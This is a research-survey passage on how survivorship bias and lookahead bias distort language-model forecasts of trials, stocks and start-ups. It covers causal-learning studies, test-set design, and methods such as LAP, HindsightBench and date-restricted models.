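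Paster and colleagues prove that a request works reliably only when knowing that a player reached the goal provides no extra information about how chance events turned out. A payment of 5 fails this condition because it reveals that the gamble went well. Their solution, ESPER, trains one network to sort the records into groups and penalises it if the groups help another network predict chance events. ESPER then labels each record with its group's average score instead of the player's actual score. In the gambling test, all the records of one gamble could form a group, so a lucky win would get the same low label as a loss.

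ESPER earned the full reward of 1 in the gambling test. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, it won 81% of games, compared with 57% for Decision Transformer. A system that used actual scores did no better with 20 times as much data, because the larger record contained the same mixture of skill and luck.

Paster and colleagues didn't test language models, so applying their result to chatbots is an inference. The inference is strongest when a user asks a model to continue a success story, such as a memoir that opens with its author already a billionaire. The most likely continuation is whatever billionaires tend to have done. If the model learned from the press that prefers bold winners, three-quarters of the successful firms in its training text were bold. Better coverage would reduce that share to a half, the correct figure. But if the bold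 strategy were a gamble that made a few people very rich and ruined everyone else, bold founders would dominate the stories of great wealth even in a perfect archive.

A request for advice is different, because the person does not specify a result. The training text also includes warnings about gambling and lessons on calculating averages, so a model that reads the payoffs of 5 and −15 in a prompt may calculate that the gamble is a bad bet. But business decisions rarely come with known payoffs, and a model may have little to rely on except stories about people who tried. ESPER needs records of the losers, so it would not fix this. An archive that left out every loss of 15 would show an average payoff of 5 for the gamble.

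### Causal statements in text

Besides cases, training text includes textbooks, reports of randomised trials, repair manuals and many sentences that directly state what causes what. A model might therefore learn about causes from the conclusions of people who investigated them, even though it could not have reached those conclusions from the cases.

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is only repeating causal facts stated in its training text. Their main example is that air gets colder at higher altitudes. A scientist could infer this from measurements in many cities and mountain ranges, while a language model can find it stated in Wikipedia. They hold that learning it from the measurements counts as understanding and that reading the article does not.

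Another example from Zečević and colleagues shows why a causal statement can be valuable. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because wealth increases both. In their simplified model, three fair coins determine whether a country is rich and whether it has other conditions that favour chocolate or prizes. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates. But if someone made a country eat a lot of chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would be only a quarter, the same as for any country. A reader can't work out the second number from a table of chocolate consumption and prizes without further assumptions. Knowing that chocolate does not cause prizes is enough, because the number is then just the overall share of countries with many laureates.

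Zečević and colleagues suggest that language models get around the limits of observational data because their training text also contains causal assumptions. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the relevant fact appeared in its training data and repeating it minimised the training error. They say that tracing each fact to its source and showing that it was the best answer for training would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, so they tested only whether models give correct causal answers.

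Zečević and colleagues originally tested GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, which are now far out of date. The models correctly answered between 20% and 50% of 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B and B causes C". GPT-4, added later, answered all 20, but an early version of the paper was online by then, so the questions may have been in its training data. GPT-4 did no better than the older models at recovering known causal diagrams from the names of the variables. Rewording a question could also change the diagram that GPT-3 produced, as one would expect if it was matching phrases.

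Low scores do little to support the conjecture, because it is about why models get some answers right. A better test is whether models can answer questions about facts that no one has written down. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things with names such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It can't have read what a Quab causes, although it had surely read many arguments of the same form. Supporters of the conjecture could reply that it was repeating the form of the argument, but if repetition includes applying a familiar form to new facts, it's hard to say what evidence would count against the conjecture.

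Causal statements in training text can correct or reinforce the bias that a model learns from selected records. One accurate report of a trial that randomly assigned strategies to firms could correct the impression left by thousands of success stories. But an author who studies only the firms that the press admired may write that boldness causes success, and a model could repeat this claim as readily as the fact about altitude. Zečević and colleagues note that the statements a model reads are not guaranteed to be true.

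### Learning to experiment

The parrot argument is about learning causal facts. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could instead learn how to discover causes. They compare this to someone who learns to be a scientist by reading about other people's experiments and then carries out new ones.

In their first test, five variables, A to E, influenced each other in a pattern that changed in every round. An expert program set each variable in turn, measured the effect on the others, and then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network only to predict the expert's actions, so it never set a variable itself during training. They also left out of the training data every pattern in which D affected E, even indirectly.

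The researchers then let the trained network act in new rounds, where the main influence on E passed through D. It earned close to the highest possible reward. It could not have learned that D affects E from its training data, in which D never affected E. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched four simpler strategies, including two based on correlations and one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value. Follow-up tests showed that the network needed to run its own experiments in each new round and could not rely on watching the variables alone.

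In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each round, and a cue indicated which ones. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations that never appeared in training.

Verbal explanations helped in a more complicated game with objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, and players could change an object to find out which. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was always unique in all three features, so the actions and rewards alone weren't enough to identify which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. The same method worked for colour and texture.

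Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version of this game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. They gave it four worked examples in which two of the three features had determined the reward, then tested it on the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked examples that worked well for the two familiar features, so the result shows what the model could do with good help rather than how it would normally perform.

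Lampinen and colleagues respond directly to the claim that models only recite. They point out that experimental results are still experimental results when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. They do not claim that reading is as good as experimenting or that confounding is harmless, and their tests used small systems with few possible actions. Their result is also compatible with part of the claim they respond to. A model that has learned how to experiment still can't rerun the histories of a thousand firms, so it may have to rely on what people have written when someone asks it about strategy.

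### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) takes a position between the two sides, arguing that language models have not learned causality by experimenting but have absorbed how scientists write about interventions. A textbook on oscillators might explain that fixing the middle one in place disconnects the two ends. Such sentences follow real causal structure because their authors understood it. The argument is persuasive for textbooks but much weaker for business journalism, where an author may have studied only survivors.

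A model trained on a causal statement may still be unable to use it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models reasoned no better about causes when the relevant text had been in their training data. This counts against the simplest version of the parrot view, in which a model can repeat any fact it has read. The study could not determine whether the models had failed to learn the causal patterns or had learned them but couldn't recall or apply them.

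Researchers have also found some evidence in small models trained from scratch, where they can control everything the model reads. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports preliminary signs that small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on artificial data rather than ordinary language, can generate stories about what would have happened if something had been different. Arpit, whose artificial sequences showed how consequences can distort a prediction, also proves that under certain conditions next-token prediction makes a model rely on a quantity's direct causes. Ordinary writing often starts with the outcome, so it may not meet those conditions by itself. Arpit proposes to train this reliance deliberately, by using the model's predictions from sequences in causal order as the training targets for sequences in other orders.

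Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "causal". The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes finding the causal relations expressed in a passage from predicting effects and imagining alternatives. It warns that "intervention" in this research often means a change described in text, not a change to the process that produced the data. A model could correctly report that a magazine profile attributes a firm's success to boldness, and do well on a reading test, even if the profile is wrong about the firm.

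The experiments that favour passive learning also used unusually complete records. In the five-variable test, the expert set every variable and the network saw every result, including null results. Journals omit many null results, so a model that learns from them may become better at proposing experiments than at recognising that one has failed.

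## Building a test set that contains the failures

Developers usually test a model on cases held back from training, but those cases have normally passed through the same filter as the rest of the record.

The press that ignores strategy covered 78 firms, of which 60 succeeded, although only 100 of all 1,000 firms succeeded. Suppose one model gives every firm a 77% chance of success and another gives every firm 10%. A researcher compares them using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

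| | Score on firms in the press | Score on all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Model that says 77% | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Model that says 10% | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The test on published firms gives the biased model a much better score, so a developer who relied on it would choose the wrong model.

### Following every attempt from the start

To build a better test, the researcher first defines the attempts it covers, such as every company that opened in a certain city in 2015. The researcher then draws a random sample from a list made before the outcomes were known, finds out what happened to each case, and reports how many were impossible to trace.

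The definition determines which failures the test can include. Investors keep good records of the companies they fund, but *DealsFlow* (2026), which describes a system for screening investment proposals, acknowledges that only funded deals have observed outcomes. A test based on those deals would leave out founders whom every investor rejected. Starting from when founders first have an idea would include them, but nobody keeps a list of those ideas.

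Random sampling takes a lot of work when success is rare. If 1% of attempts succeed, a researcher has to follow 10,000 attempts to get about 100 successes. It takes less work to include every success and a random fraction of the failures, as in a case-control study, but the researcher must know that fraction to restore the true base rate.

Following cases takes time, and a start-up may need a decade to succeed. Researchers can avoid the wait by using an old list of cases, but the model's training text may already include their outcomes. To reduce this risk, researchers can remove names or choose cases that ended after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

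### Sampling from trial registries

Clinical trials suit this procedure well because registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov list trials before they end. An entry describes the treatment, the comparison group and the measure for judging whether the treatment worked. A researcher can write a question from the entry and fill in the answer when the results appear.

Lee proposed two experiments based on this registry but did not run them. In the first, researchers would select 200 to 500 completed trials and show several language models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. The models would estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects them to overestimate the chances of the trials that failed.

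Comparing the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded is a better check for bias than looking only at the failed trials. High forecasts for failed trials would not prove that a forecaster is too optimistic overall. If half of all trials succeed, a forecaster who can't tell successes from failures might give every trial a 50% chance, including those that failed, and still be right on average.

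Lee also plans to measure the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The ROC-AUC measures how well a model ranks trials, but it can't detect optimism, because adding ten points to every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged.

The size of the sample also limits what the experiment could detect. With 400 trials, of which half succeed, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is

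1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

If a model's forecasts averaged 53%, it might be slightly too optimistic, or the sample might just contain fewer successes than usual. The experiment could not reliably detect a bias of less than about 5 points. Lee wants to compare trials in different phases of testing, but a group of 100 trials would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,400 trials.

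Lee's second experiment would vary which records of related trials the models receive before making their forecasts. The five conditions are no records, only successes, only failures, both, and both with an analysis of why each failure happened. The analysis would separate studies with flawed methods from sound studies that found no effect, with a third category for unclear cases. Lee expects successes alone to make forecasts worse than no records at all, and the analysed failures to help most.

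The researchers would also vary the number of failures from 10 to 200. They would need to keep the total number of records equal across conditions. Otherwise, a model given both successes and failures might do better only because it had more information about the disease.

Lee also suggests comparing fields of medicine. If publication bias causes the errors, models should be most wrong about the fields where published results exaggerate success the most. That pattern would be stronger evidence than a single average, although fields also differ in how hard their trials are to predict.

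### Trials that never report

Lee's plan to use completed trials would leave some failures out of the test set, because companies may stop a trial early if a drug appears unsafe or ineffective. Researchers could instead include every trial that began in a given year and count early stopping as an outcome.

Unreported trials would still bias the test set toward successes. Suppose that 400 trials begin and half succeed, but researchers report 90% of the successes and 60% of the failures. The public record then contains 180 successes and 120 failures, for a success rate of 60%. A model that predicts a 60% success rate would match the record even though it overestimates the true rate by ten percentage points.

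The true success rate would be 45% if all 100 unreported trials failed and 70% if they all succeeded. This range is too wide to show whether a forecast of 60% is optimistic, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 60% with a small margin of error.

In *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), participants submit forecasts before a three-month window opens, and the test scores only trials whose first public results appear during that window. This prevents participants from looking up the answers in advance. But the test leaves out trials that never report results, so the success rate among the scored trials may be too high.

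The two sets of past trials that Wang and colleagues released are also smaller than they look. One has 605 questions about 314 trials, and the other has 857 questions about 240. A drug that fails on one measure is likely to fail on related ones, so four questions about one trial provide less evidence than four about different trials.

### How well models predict trials

Language models have not done well at this task. *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025) tested how well five models predicted whether each of 1,000 recent trials would finish or stop early. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on finished trials and accuracy on stopped ones, ranged from 51.0% for o3-mini to 59.3% for GPT-4o. A model that always predicts "finished" would get 50%. The models also performed close to chance at identifying why a trial had stopped.

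These results concern whether trials were completed, not whether the treatments worked, and a completed trial can still find that a drug is useless. The models are also old. The low scores don't show that the models were too optimistic, because a forecaster can be bad at telling which trials will be completed without being consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

Doane (2025), in *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, got better results by training a model specifically for the task. From a collection of 101,145 completed trials, Doane trained BioBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, on those from before 2019 and tested it on the later ones. BioBERT predicted which trials would succeed with a ROC-AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for simpler methods.

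BioBERT's Brier score of 0.185 is harder to interpret. Doane reports that this is 40% less error than forecasts based on the drug industry's usual success rates, which implies that those forecasts scored about 0.31. Predicting a 50% chance of success for every trial would also beat them, with a score of 0.25. The industry rates evidently didn't fit these trials, perhaps because the collection included only completed trials or defined success differently. Much of BioBERT's advantage may therefore come from learning the collection's own success rate.

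Results from 2026 are not much more encouraging. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of language-model system with older, simpler machine-learning methods on their two sets of trials. The older methods remained competitive and sometimes did better. Giving the language models information about similar completed trials brought small and inconsistent gains, and web search had mixed results. *DeepImagine* (2026), which uses one of the same sets, warns that earlier tests included trials whose outcomes had probably appeared in the models' training text. High scores on those tests may therefore be partly due to memorization.

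### Investment strategies and delisted shares

Some researchers have reported that language models can beat the stock market, but they often tested the models on a few well-known companies over less than a year. One group used three stocks over three months. Many chose companies such as Tesla and Amazon, which were already famous for their success.

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tougher test called FINSABER and applies it to FinMem and FinAgent, two systems in which a language model decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock.

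Li and colleagues first repeated an earlier test on four stocks from October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's reported return on Tesla was 62%, but they got 20% with one version of its language model and 5% with another. Both returns were still much better than buying and holding Tesla, which lost 20%. But buying and holding beat FinMem on Netflix and Microsoft.

Li and colleagues then extended the test to cover 2004 to 2024, or as much of that period as was available for each stock. Finally, they replaced the famous stocks with companies chosen from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They chose from the companies in the index at the start of each test period, including those that later disappeared from the stock exchange. One version picked five companies at random, while another picked those whose prices had recently risen. The table gives average annual returns.

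| Stocks | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 37.8% | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Netflix | 23.9% | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Random companies | 6.7% | −0.1% | 4.5% |
| Companies with rising prices | 9.9% | 3.6% | 14.0% |

FinAgent earned more than buying and holding when it traded stocks with rising prices, but it took large risks. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides average returns above a safe investment by how much those returns vary, was 0.10, against 0.38 for buying and holding. Neither system beat the market by a statistically significant amount after accounting for its exposure to market movements.

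Buying and holding requires no skill, but it earned an average of 22% a year on the four famous stocks and less than 7% on the random ones. Almost any strategy that mostly held the famous four would have looked impressive.

FINSABER changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from including delisted companies. Li and colleagues cite research on investment funds that found survivorship bias distorted annual returns by only 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Most of the difference probably comes from picking stocks that were already known to have done well.

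FINSABER also doesn't show that success stories in the training text caused the bad trades. Li and colleagues found that the systems were too cautious when the market rose sharply and too aggressive when it fell. Excessive optimism alone would have led them to take too much risk in both situations. The training text may have covered what later happened to some of these companies, but that should have improved the systems' trades, so their poor performance is still informative.

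### Predicting which founders succeed

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict a founder's success from an anonymised summary of their education and career. A founder counted as successful if their company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or went public at a value above $500 million. A founder counted as a failure if their company had raised between $100,000 and $4 million but did not reach a major success within eight years.

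Of the 9,000 founders in VCBench, 810 (9%) succeeded. Chen and colleagues put the real success rate at 1.9% and estimate that there were about 45,000 comparable US start-ups. If both figures are right, about 855 founders succeeded, and VCBench includes almost all of the successes but only about 19% of the failures.

Of the nine models tested, GPT-4o had the best overall score. About 29% of the founders it picked succeeded, 3.2 times the test set's base rate of 9%. Leading investment firms do 2.9 times as well as the real base rate of 1.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can outperform human experts, but they warn that the multiples may change when success is rarer.

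Their published figures allow a rough correction. GPT-4o picked 16% of the successful founders and about 4% of the unsuccessful ones. If it picked at the same rates in a population where 1.9% succeed, about 7% of its picks would be successful. That is far below 29% but 3.9 times the base rate, so the correction makes GPT-4o look better relative to the investors.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Investors have to compete for deals, so they can't fund every founder they like, while a model can pick anyone in the file. Chen and colleagues removed founders whom a model had identified at least twice in privacy tests. Successful founders were about three times as easy to identify, so this step probably removed some of the best-known successes. Removing cases that a model might remember can therefore filter the test set by outcome.

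Ihlamur (2026) later found in *When Career Data Runs Out* that one simple rule scores nearly as well on VCBench as a program with 28 features. The rule predicts success if a founder has already sold a company or taken one public. VCBench's score combines the accuracy of a model's picks with the share of successes it finds. On a sample of 900 founders, the rule scored 0.289, the program scored 0.303, and a language model reading the summaries scored 0.127.

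But 84% of the successful founders had not previously sold a company or taken one public. Ihlamur found no reliable way to distinguish them from the founders who failed using their education and careers. A model could thus do fairly well on VCBench by learning that founders who have succeeded before tend to succeed again. This may be because they are skilled or because investors give them more money, and VCBench doesn't separate these explanations.

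*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) came closer to following every attempt. It covers 67,292 launches that Product Hunt, a website for new products, featured between 2019 and 2025, and records which companies raised a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of investment, within 18 months. Only 528 launches, or 0.78%, were followed by one. Product Hunt had selected these launches from a larger group, but before anyone knew which companies would get funding.

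The researchers gave three Gemini models figures such as votes and comments for each launch, but no names. The models ranked the launches better than chance but worse than a basic statistical method. The difference is uncertain because the comparison included only 53 successes. The researchers also gave the models the success rate, 0.78%, so the test can't show whether they would have estimated it correctly without being given it.

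PHBench has missing cases too, and they may include successes, which would distort the test just as missing failures would. About 80% of launches with working websites had no match in Crunchbase, the database that supplied the funding records, and Ihlamur and colleagues counted them all as failures. Some of those companies may have raised money, so the true success rate could be higher than 0.78%.

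Hindsight can also enter through the information that a test gives the model. Ihlamur and colleagues collected the number of followers each product's makers had in 2026, up to seven years after the launch, and a company's success may have attracted some of those followers. *DIALECTIC* (2026), another system for evaluating start-ups, reduced this risk by using a copy of Crunchbase from January 2022. Some risk remains because that copy may still describe a company as it looked after the decision the model has to make.

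### Signs of a bad test set

An implausibly high success rate in a test set suggests that failures are missing, but it must be compared with the real-world rate for the same kind of event. Lee cites a figure that over 90% of drugs entering clinical trials never win approval. A test set in which half of all trials succeed could still be sound, because a drug usually has to pass several trials. If it must pass three and has a 50% chance each time, only 12.5% of drugs will pass them all. A test set in which half of the drugs win approval would be much more suspicious.

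Famous names are another warning sign. A random sample of companies founded in 2012 should be mostly businesses that few people remember. If a reader recognises most of the names, someone probably chose the companies because of what happened to them later.

A researcher can also create the bias by searching for stories. Someone testing whether changing strategy helps a company might search newspapers for companies that did so, but will find only the ones that interested a reporter. Searching for failures as well would mostly add spectacular failures.

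## Keeping the known outcome out of the forecast

A test set that includes every failure can still give misleading results if the model's training text contains the outcomes or accounts shaped by them. In a forecasting test, the resulting error is called lookahead bias.

A headline of 28 July 2020 read "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients". The next day, Kodak's shares rose about another 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B whether the headline was good, bad or neutral for the share price. Its answer was "good", with full confidence.

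Llama may have learned this outcome in training rather than forecast it, because its training text runs to December 2023 and almost certainly includes articles about Kodak's jump. When Gao and colleagues left out the headline and asked only whether Kodak's share price went up or down on 29 July 2020, Llama gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The headline is also a poor test of whether a model can work out the effect of a loan, because it reports that the price had already tripled.

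Hindsight can affect a model's forecast even if the model can't reproduce the specific result. It may be unable to state Kodak's share price but have been trained on many later accounts of how the pandemic affected drug companies. Those accounts may raise the probability it gives to the rise, as knowing the outcome raised the probabilities that Fischhoff's students gave.

### Measuring what a model remembers

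Gao and colleagues measure memory with a question that contains only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the researchers read off the probability it gives to each word. The lookahead propensity, or LAP, is the probability that the model commits to a direction:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

LAP is almost exactly 1 for Kodak. It measures whether the model claims to know the answer, so a model that confidently remembers the wrong direction would also score 1.

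The researchers calculated LAP for headlines about 1,587 US companies from 2012 to 2023. Llama put nearly all its probability on "unknown" in about 42% of cases, and LAP was at least 0.95 in about 23%. They then asked 7,806 questions about 2024, after the training text ended, and LAP stayed below 0.0001 on all of them.

Next, they checked whether the memories were accurate. They subtracted P(down) from P(up) and found that the difference predicted the next day's return in the half of cases with the highest LAP, but not in the other half.

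Remembering an outcome does not prove that a model uses the memory when it reads a headline. Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast as

forecast = best honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

Here L is how much of the outcome the model remembers, γ is how much it uses what it remembers, and the surprise is the part of the outcome nobody could have predicted. Suppose the news justified a forecast of 2% and the share price rose 10%, so the surprise was 8 points. If L and γ are both 0.5, the model forecasts 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4%. Its error falls from 8 points to 6 without any improvement in its reasoning.

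To find out whether γ is above zero, the researchers fitted this equation, with further adjustments for the company and the date:

next-day return = a × J + b × LAP + c × (J × LAP)

J is +1 if the model judges the headline good, 0 if neutral and −1 if bad. If c is positive, the judgement predicts returns better when the model claims to remember the day. The estimates were 0.141 for a and 0.162 for c. A headline judged good therefore went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher than one judged neutral when LAP was 0, and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1.

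Another possible explanation for this result is that share prices react more strongly to big stories, which are also the ones Llama remembers best. Gao and colleagues report that the effect lost statistical significance in 2024, but LAP barely varied that year, so an effect would have been hard to detect. Llama's judgements still predicted returns in 2024, which shows that its forecasts did not depend entirely on memory.

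The test can also miss very strong memory. If γ and L are both 1, the forecast equals the outcome, and a one-point rise in the forecast goes with a one-point rise in the return, just as it does for the best forecast made without knowing the outcome. The researchers' proof avoids this problem by assuming that the relationship never weakens as LAP rises.

### Auditing a model with true and false dates

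*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) describes an audit that needs only a model's written answers. For one of 258 months from January 2005 to June 2026, the model receives only US economic figures that were public at the time. The model then proposes eight trading hypotheses, each with a predicted direction.

The audit presents every snapshot in four versions. One includes the date and other clues to the period, one includes only the date, one hides the date and the clues, and one has a false date 66 months from the true one.

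Jia compares how often the model makes pessimistic predictions in 11 crisis months, such as those in late 2008, and in 36 calm months. Suppose a model makes pessimistic predictions 70% of the time in crisis months and 40% in calm months when it is given the date, but 45% and 40% when it isn't. The gap is 30 points with the date and 5 without it, so the date adds 25 points to the gap.

Jia uses false dates to test whether a model's pessimism follows the date it is shown or the economic data. Jia sorts the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, first by the false date and then by the true one, and measures the gap in pessimism between the two groups each time. The first gap minus the second was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, at 49.5 points. The models most affected by false dates often wrote about events from the false year.

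Two further probes test whether the model can date a snapshot without clues and whether it can recall which way the market moved in a given month. Jia approximates LAP by repeating the recall question 20 times to estimate the probability of each answer.

Jia audited 15 models from seven developers. Showing the models the date made all six from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 more pessimistic about crises, but none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. Size does not explain the pattern, because a much smaller Qwen model from 2026 showed the effect and Llama 3.1 70B did not, even though it recalled past market movements. Newer models differ from older ones in both their training methods and how recent their training text is, and Jia could not determine which matters.

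Some of the date's effect may come from legitimate knowledge. An economist in November 2008 would have known about bank failures that did not yet show in the official statistics, and would have been pessimistic without hindsight. The date lets a model use both that news and what happened later, and the audit does not separate the two.

The result can also depend on how the model is run. For one Qwen model, the date's effect was 19.3 points when the model's numbers were stored in a compact format, but only 5.6 points in a more precise format, which is statistically compatible with no effect. Researchers repeating the audit therefore need to use the same settings. The full audit cost between $19 and $30 for the mid-priced commercial models.

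### Preventing lookahead bias

Researchers can try to prevent lookahead bias by changing the questions, the instructions or the model.

| Remedy | What it removes | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about events after the cutoff | All knowledge of the outcome | Long waits and few cases | The cutoff is wrong, or the model can search the web |
| Hide names and dates | Cues that prompt recall | Useful details about the case | Other details reveal the case or the period |
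| Tell the model to ignore later knowledge | Some direct references to later events | Very little | The model still uses what it knows |
| Train a model only on earlier text | Later outcomes and accounts of them | A new and usually weaker model | Later text enters with the wrong date |

Waiting for new outcomes is the most reliable of these methods for an existing model. It suits forecasting experiments that have no results yet, but it produces few cases at first. When a developer releases a model with a later cutoff, its training data may include the outcomes of some of the questions.

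The stated cutoff can also be wrong. Jia measured the last month for which each of 12 models still answered that it remembered market movements, and the results ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven models with official cutoffs, five had measured dates three to eight months earlier, one matched, and one was a month later. An early measured date doesn't prove that the training data contains nothing later, so it is safer to use the later of the measured and official dates.

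One model's results show how much the choice of date can matter. The model identified the year in 11 of 16 snapshots (69%) supposedly from after its cutoff. But Jia found that its memory covered 9 of the 17 months in that period. In the months after its memory ended, it got 3 of 8 right (38%), presumably by inference from the economic figures.

### Hiding names and dates

That 38% also shows why anonymisation can fail. A model may work out the date from inflation and unemployment figures, even if it has no memory of the period. However, a Qwen model from 2026 correctly dated only 9% of the anonymised snapshots. Jia found that its predictions changed substantially when it saw the date, so hiding the date removed an important cue for that model.

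Removing only the date may not keep the known outcome out of the forecast. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date added 14.4 points to the gap between crisis and calm months, and the other clues added another 19.4, more than half of the 33.8-point total. Comparing only a full snapshot with an anonymised one would have measured the total but not how much came from the date and how much from the other clues.

Hiding a company's name can improve forecasts for reasons unrelated to hindsight. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) cites research by Glasserman and Lin in which anonymised headlines led to better trading decisions, even for a period covered by the model's training data. The name apparently distracted the model more than its knowledge of later events helped. A change in performance after anonymisation therefore doesn't directly measure lookahead bias.

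Some cases are too well known to disguise, and removing them can filter the test set by outcome, as it probably did in VCBench.

### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models on 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. If the instruction worked, models would do equally well on questions that resolved before and after their real training cutoffs. Arunkumar and colleagues reported a 52% performance gap between pretended and real ignorance. The two sets necessarily contained different questions, so some of the gap could reflect a difference in difficulty.

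*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction to answer as of an earlier date on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. The instruction worked better when a question mentioned a later event than when the event only affected the answer. For example, a question about how busy airports will be in 2020 doesn't mention the pandemic, but a model trained on text about it may give a low number. On multiple-choice questions of this second kind, the models chose the answer that fitted the earlier date between 39% and 62% of the time.

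Asking GPT-4o to think step by step reduced its success on these questions from 51% to 25%. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to retrieve relevant facts, including those it is supposed to ignore. They got better results by asking models to state the date restriction and then recall relevant facts from before that date, which raised GPT-4o's success rate to 66%.

In another test, the researchers told Llama to pretend that its knowledge ended at a cutoff in or before the year of a historical event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Across 900 events, the improved prompt raised its success rate from 72% to 90%. But the correct answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test doesn't show whether Llama could still use its knowledge from before the cutoff.

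### Models that stop at a date

A model cannot have memorized text that was not in its training data. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers selected web pages by the date a program copied them, which keeps out later edits.

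The test covered 61,290 company-day pairs with news headlines. In the version without hindsight, each headline was judged by a model whose training text ended the year before. Buying shares with good news and betting against those with bad news produced a Sharpe ratio of 3.20. The ratio rose to 3.65 when the 2024 model judged all the headlines, including those from years covered by its training text.

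Yan and colleagues also measured how much the later model's extra knowledge helped by subtracting the earlier model's judgement of each headline from the later model's. When this difference rose by one standard deviation, the next day's return was 0.264 percentage points higher. All twelve models had the same design, the same amount of training text and similar general abilities, so the result probably isn't explained by the later model being better at reading headlines.

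The 2024 model averaged 41.8 across seven standard tests, while SmolLM-1.7B, a slightly larger model without a date restriction, averaged 41.1. The date restriction therefore puts the 2024 model at little disadvantage to other small models. The bigger problem is that small models are weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, it scored 23.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

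*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar family of models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. An automatic evaluator rated the tested versions' answers better than those of a small Qwen model only 13% to 17% of the time, but the Qwen model was trained on about 31 times as much text. No version correctly named a president elected after its cutoff, which is reassuring, though this test would reveal only obvious leaks.

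In a trading test, He and colleagues found that ChronoGPT-Instruct achieved at least 54% of the performance of larger models that had read later text. The remaining gap could be due to hindsight or to the larger models' greater ability, so 54% is a cautious lower limit on the share of their performance that doesn't come from hindsight.

Post-training can also bring in later knowledge. A study by He and colleagues used some example answers that GPT-3 had written, and used GPT-4.1 to reject anything that depended on events after 1999. But a modern model can write about the 1990s from a modern point of view without mentioning a later event. Yan and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by building answers only from words in the dated source documents and a short list of common words.

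Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, similarly restricted the pretraining data for TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, to text from 1700 to 1913. To test the cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025 and measured the probability the model assigned to a description of each event. TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, while a modern Llama model showed no such decline.

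The researchers then tested TypewriterLM on 1,744 of the events. Its most accurate version gave the right year and correct details for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. If it had been equally accurate on the later events, it would have answered about 72 of 1,168 correctly instead of about one. The test can still easily miss small leaks, because TypewriterLM can't recall most of what is in its training text.

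Some later text did get through. Library catalogues sometimes list a journal under the year it began, so volumes from after 1913 can have an earlier date. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to this problem.

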